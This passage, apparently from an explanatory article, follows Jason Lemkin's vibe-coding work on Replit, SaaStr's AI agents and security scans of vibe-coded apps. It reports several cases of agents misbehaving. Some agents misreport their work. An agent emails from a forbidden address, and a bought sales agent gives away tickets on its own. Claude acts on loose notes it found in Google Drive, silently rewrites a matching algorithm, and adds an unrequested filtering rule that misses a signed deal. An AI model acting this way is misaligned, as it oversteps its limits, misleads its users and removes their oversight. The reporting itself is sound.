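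Replit has since made the separation stricter. According to its documentation, the agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot modify the database itself. Changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted table, still reach the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy, and waits for approval. The user therefore makes the final check, but may not understand the warning. For example, a user who renames a column and does not confirm the new name when Replit asks will lose the column's data.

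The second fix made rollback easier. Rollback had already worked for Lemkin, so the main gain was that users could now find it and run it with one click. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation so it could tell users about features such as rollback. Lemkin was cautious about this change, writing that the agent would "presumably" now describe the recovery options correctly.

The fourth fix, a planning-only mode, was still in development. It would let users talk to the agent without risking their code or data. Had it been available, Lemkin could have used it to ask questions during his freeze. But he pointed out that it did not seem to enforce a freeze, since the agent could change the app again as soon as the user went back to building. He considered enforcing a freeze an unsolved problem on every vibe coding platform.

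None of the four fixes dealt with the invented people or the false report about the unit test. Lemkin advised using tools like Replit Agent for prototypes and non-critical apps, and keeping traditional development for systems a business depended on. He also wanted experienced developers to review AI-written code before release. By that standard, he should not have built his matchmaking app as he did.

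### Simpler apps and a longer schedule

Lemkin kept building, but he chose different projects. In SaaStr's *We've Now Shipped 3 Vibe Coded Apps to Production*, he described three that he had released within about 30 days: a new homepage, a calculator that estimates what a startup is worth, and a page where founders could chat with an AI mentor.

Lemkin had kept the difficult parts away from Replit Agent. For the calculator, he analyzed more than 4,000 venture capital deals in Claude, checked the results, and reduced them to three simple tables. Replit Agent only had to build an interface that looked up the answers. For the mentor, the agent put a new page around an existing chatbot from another company. Lemkin left SaaStr's ten years of articles on WordPress because he did not trust the agent with them.

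Even the calculator had a rounding error that skewed valuations by 37 percent for deals under $5 million. Lemkin took three weeks to catch it because it appeared only with certain inputs. Like the fake matching algorithm, the calculator produced answers that looked reasonable.

The matchmaking app had still not shipped after more than 100 hours of work. Lemkin also revealed that, on the agent's advice, he had added an elaborate system of user permissions, which broke and leaked data. He wrote that he had been "spending $8,000 a month on Replit", although in July that figure had been a forecast.

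SaaStr published his fullest advice in September 2025, when he counted five working apps. His guide has nine steps:

1. Build an ambitious app in one short session, then click on everything to see how much of it is fake.
2. Find vibe-coded apps that other people have really released, and learn their limits.
3. Decide what the live app will need, including who will maintain it.
4. Describe the app in two or three pages of plain English, and have Claude turn them into a formal list of requirements.
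5. Put each major feature on its own page.
6. Learn one platform thoroughly, especially its rollback system.
7. Test everything the agent claims to have finished.
8. Plan for security and growth before collecting any user data.
9. Allow a month for a real business app, with 60 percent of it for testing.

The last step shows how much his expectations had changed. He still thought an app would take about a month, but in July he had set aside only 7 of 30 days for integration and testing, and 60 percent would be 18 days. He also warned that the work would continue after launch. He had published updates to the new site, SaaStr.ai, 22 times in 17 days, and all five apps had trouble sending email.

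He recommended working out simple algorithms in advance, as he had done for the calculator. He also told readers to have a developer with security experience review everything once the app was live. His July rules had excluded hiring a developer, so he had given up part of the original experiment.

Lemkin called the matchmaking app his "spectacular failure" and now blamed many of his own choices. He had made the algorithm too complicated to debug, left security too late, and put everything on one or two pages. In July he had mostly complained about what Replit lacked. Both explanations are valid, because a simpler app would have been easier to check but would still have used the same database for testing and live use.

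The guide contains some careless mistakes. Lemkin wrote "today, in 2024" in a text about apps he built in 2025, and his list of five apps has six entries. He also wrote that thousands of database entries were "gone" without mentioning that he got them back.

### Ten apps and 750,000 uses

About 125 days after he started, Lemkin gave a talk at Replit on what he had learned. In SaaStr (2025), he reported more than ten apps with over 750,000 uses and said the agent had gone from "tool to teammate". He credited newer versions of the agent, which remembered how his existing apps worked. He said the July attempt had failed because he started with too complex an app and the agent was too immature.

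The number of uses is weak evidence of whether he had reached his original goal. By late May 2026, Lemkin (2026) counted more than 1.1 million uses across at least 12 apps. But the valuation calculator accounted for over 1 million of those, according to SaaStr, so the other apps together had at most about a tenth. About ten of the apps shared one codebase and one web address, and could equally be called sections of a website. The apps attracted real users, but a calculator is much easier to get right than software that businesses pay for and rely on.

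Several of SaaStr's other figures do not fit together:

| SaaStr's figure | Why it is doubtful |
|---|---|
| 275,000 startup valuations a month (late 2025) | All the apps together gained only about 350,000 uses over the next six months |
| 1,300 pitch deck analyses a month (late 2025) | The total was 4,500 in May 2026, but six months at that rate would add 7,800 |
| 500,000 users of SaaStr.ai in 45 days (late 2025) | The September guide gave 15,000 to 20,000 a month |
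| More than 20 AI agents in use "since May" (December 2025) | The September guide counted 12 |

The two monthly figures in the table may have been running totals. Lemkin's numbers are better treated as rough claims than as measurements, though none of this casts doubt on whether the apps exist.

### The agents of 2026

In 2026 Lemkin wrote less about apps and more about agents that did SaaStr's daily work. The company had about three employees and more than 20 agents. It had bought several of the agents, including sales agents from Salesforce and Artisan. According to SaaStr's most detailed account of its agents, it had built three of the main ones on Replit.

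The first, 10K, began in January as a dashboard of sales figures and went on to manage advertising, invoices and a newsletter with about 450,000 subscribers. Annie ran the website for SaaStr's annual conference, and QBee handled about 150 sponsors. 10K's most striking success was moving ten years of marketing data to a new system in an hour, for about $14 in AI charges. Agencies had quoted a year and about $100,000, but their quotes covered the whole migration, including the forms and web pages, which took considerably longer to move.

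The failures also continued. In December 2025 SaaStr reported four incidents in one week. In the most expensive, a sales agent that SaaStr had bought from another company tested an offer of free conference tickets on its own, costing SaaStr more than $2,000. Another agent invited people to an event in London that had already taken place.

In May 2026, minutes before going on stage at the conference, SaaStr's team asked 10K to email more than 1,000 founders and investors about a brunch. It sent the messages from an address it was forbidden to use. The rule was in the agent's stored instructions, but 10K did not check them. As with the code freeze, the rule was written down but nothing enforced it. Lemkin concluded that irreversible actions need safeguards that work even if the agent forgets the rule. SaaStr already had such a safeguard for advertisements and newsletter audiences, which a person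 had to publish by clicking a button.

Another incident that summer resembled the events of July 2025 even more closely. SaaStr was building SaaStr Connect, a product that matches chief executives with sales leaders they might hire. It is very similar to the app that failed, and Lemkin had said in *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit* that he was returning to that idea. He had connected Claude to his Google Drive and, separately, to SaaStr's apps on Replit. Claude, running Anthropic's Fable model, found a document of loose ideas in the Drive, treated them as instructions, and rewrote the algorithm that scores the matches.

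Claude did not tell Lemkin about the change. He learned of it only because a message about a conflict with the document appeared while he was in Replit, according to SaaStr's *The Agents, Episode 12, with Jason Lemkin and Amelia Lerutte*. He found no record of the session and disconnected both services. Separating the databases could not have helped, because the agent had changed the program, not the data.

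In the same week, he and his colleague Amelia Lerutte found that Fable had added an unrequested rule to their contract system. The rule skipped documents that might not be sales contracts, and it missed a signed deal because of the document's title. Lemkin called this "model aggression", his term for a model doing more than the user asked because it has concluded that the extra step is right. He found it harder to detect than an ordinary fault because each step looks reasonable. But adding restrictions could also cause trouble. After the May conference, SaaStr reported that 14 new guardrails had broken its pitch deck grader.

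By Lemkin's account, checking the agents' work now took longer than building. On one 11-hour day, an agent's reports on its own work were wrong four times in one session. In the summer of 2026, he and Lerutte were each spending eight hours a day on more than 20 agents. A year earlier, they had spent a combined 30 minutes or so a day on three.

He was still far more positive than he had been in July 2025. He wrote on SaaStr's blog that getting an app into production on Replit a year earlier "was a joke", and that the difficulty now was operating everything he had built. He had also come to regard deletions as a normal risk. After an agent destroyed PocketOS's database in spring 2026, he advised SaaStr's readers to plan for similar losses, and said human web agencies had caused them at SaaStr three times.

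### His ties to Replit

Lemkin had no obvious reason to flatter Replit when he posted about the deletion, but by 2026 he had one. Replit had published a customer story about him and invited him to speak, and it was a Diamond sponsor of SaaStr's annual conference in May, according to SaaStr's sponsor page. Masad appeared on stage there to discuss SaaStr's agents, and Replit's staff interviewed Lemkin about them. SaaStr also had an interest in the subject because it was now selling tickets to an event about running a business on agents.

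These ties are a reason to be cautious about his praise, especially the usage figures and the comparisons with human employees. His reports of failures are more credible because he kept publishing them even though they are awkward for him and his sponsor. But everything known about the agents' performance comes from SaaStr, and no outsider has checked how often they fail.

### What this means for people who cannot program

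Lemkin's later success shows that someone can run useful software without reading its code. He admitted in 2026 that he did not know how 10K or SaaStr Connect worked internally. But he had spent much of his career running software companies, and he knew how to specify a product, test it and decide which faults mattered. He could also work on the apps for most of the day and afford a $2,000 mistake.

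Lemkin's guide recommended vibe coding to founders and product people with "some technical background" who needed something they could not buy and would maintain it. He advised against it for anyone who handled sensitive data without security expertise. That rules out many of the people Replit was targeting in 2025 with its "0 coding skills" promotion. Masad told the SaaStr audience in 2026 that the industry's "one prompt, build anything" marketing had been bad, because many customers tried, gave up and never came back.

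Lemkin had become more optimistic about beginners by then. Lerutte, who built QBee, was less technical than Lemkin and knew only some HTML. Yet he told Replit's staff that she "can build anything", according to SaaStr. Her experience is better evidence than his that a non-programmer can do this work, but she had him as a colleague and months of full-time practice. Lemkin also said that his one-sentence requests worked because the agents already had so much context, and that new users should still write specifications.

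Others had worse results. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and reported cases, describes a non-technical founder who launched a paid service called Enrichlead in March 2025, built entirely with the AI coding tool Cursor. Within 48 hours, outsiders had exploited exposed access keys and bypassed the paywall, and the founder soon shut it down. Lemkin had originally planned something similar, to sell software that no programmer had examined. Michels and colleagues chose such cases to show that these failures happen, not to measure how often. They also misreport a detail of Lemkin's case, writing that the agent wrongly said it could recover the data, when it had wrongly said it could not.

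Security companies have looked for similar faults on a larger scale. According to Michels and colleagues, Escape.tech scanned about 1,400 vibe-coded apps in October 2025 and found 2,038 serious vulnerabilities and more than 400 exposed secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Those totals do not show how many apps were affected, since one app can have many vulnerabilities.

A larger search by the Israeli company RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other files made with Replit, Lovable, Base44 and Netlify. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026) reports that about 5,000 looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. The share with sensitive data is therefore either about 1.3 percent or a little over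 0.5 percent. Neither figure measures the risk for a typical vibe-coded app, because the search covered only material that was already public.

Axios confirmed several of the exposures itself, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank and full customer service conversations from a British cabinet supplier. But the platforms disputed what the findings meant. Masad said that users choose whether an app is public and can change the setting with one click, and that RedAccess had given Replit only 24 hours' notice and no list of affected users. Lovable and Wix, which owns Base44, said they had not received the web addresses they needed to investigate. Wix added that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose.

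RedAccess and Escape.tech both sell security services, and neither set of figures includes a comparison with apps written by professionals, who also leave data exposed. The RedAccess findings suggest that some of the danger is unrelated to whether the user can read code. On some of the platforms, apps were public unless the user changed a setting. A person with no technical training could have prevented the leak by changing it, but only if they knew it existed.
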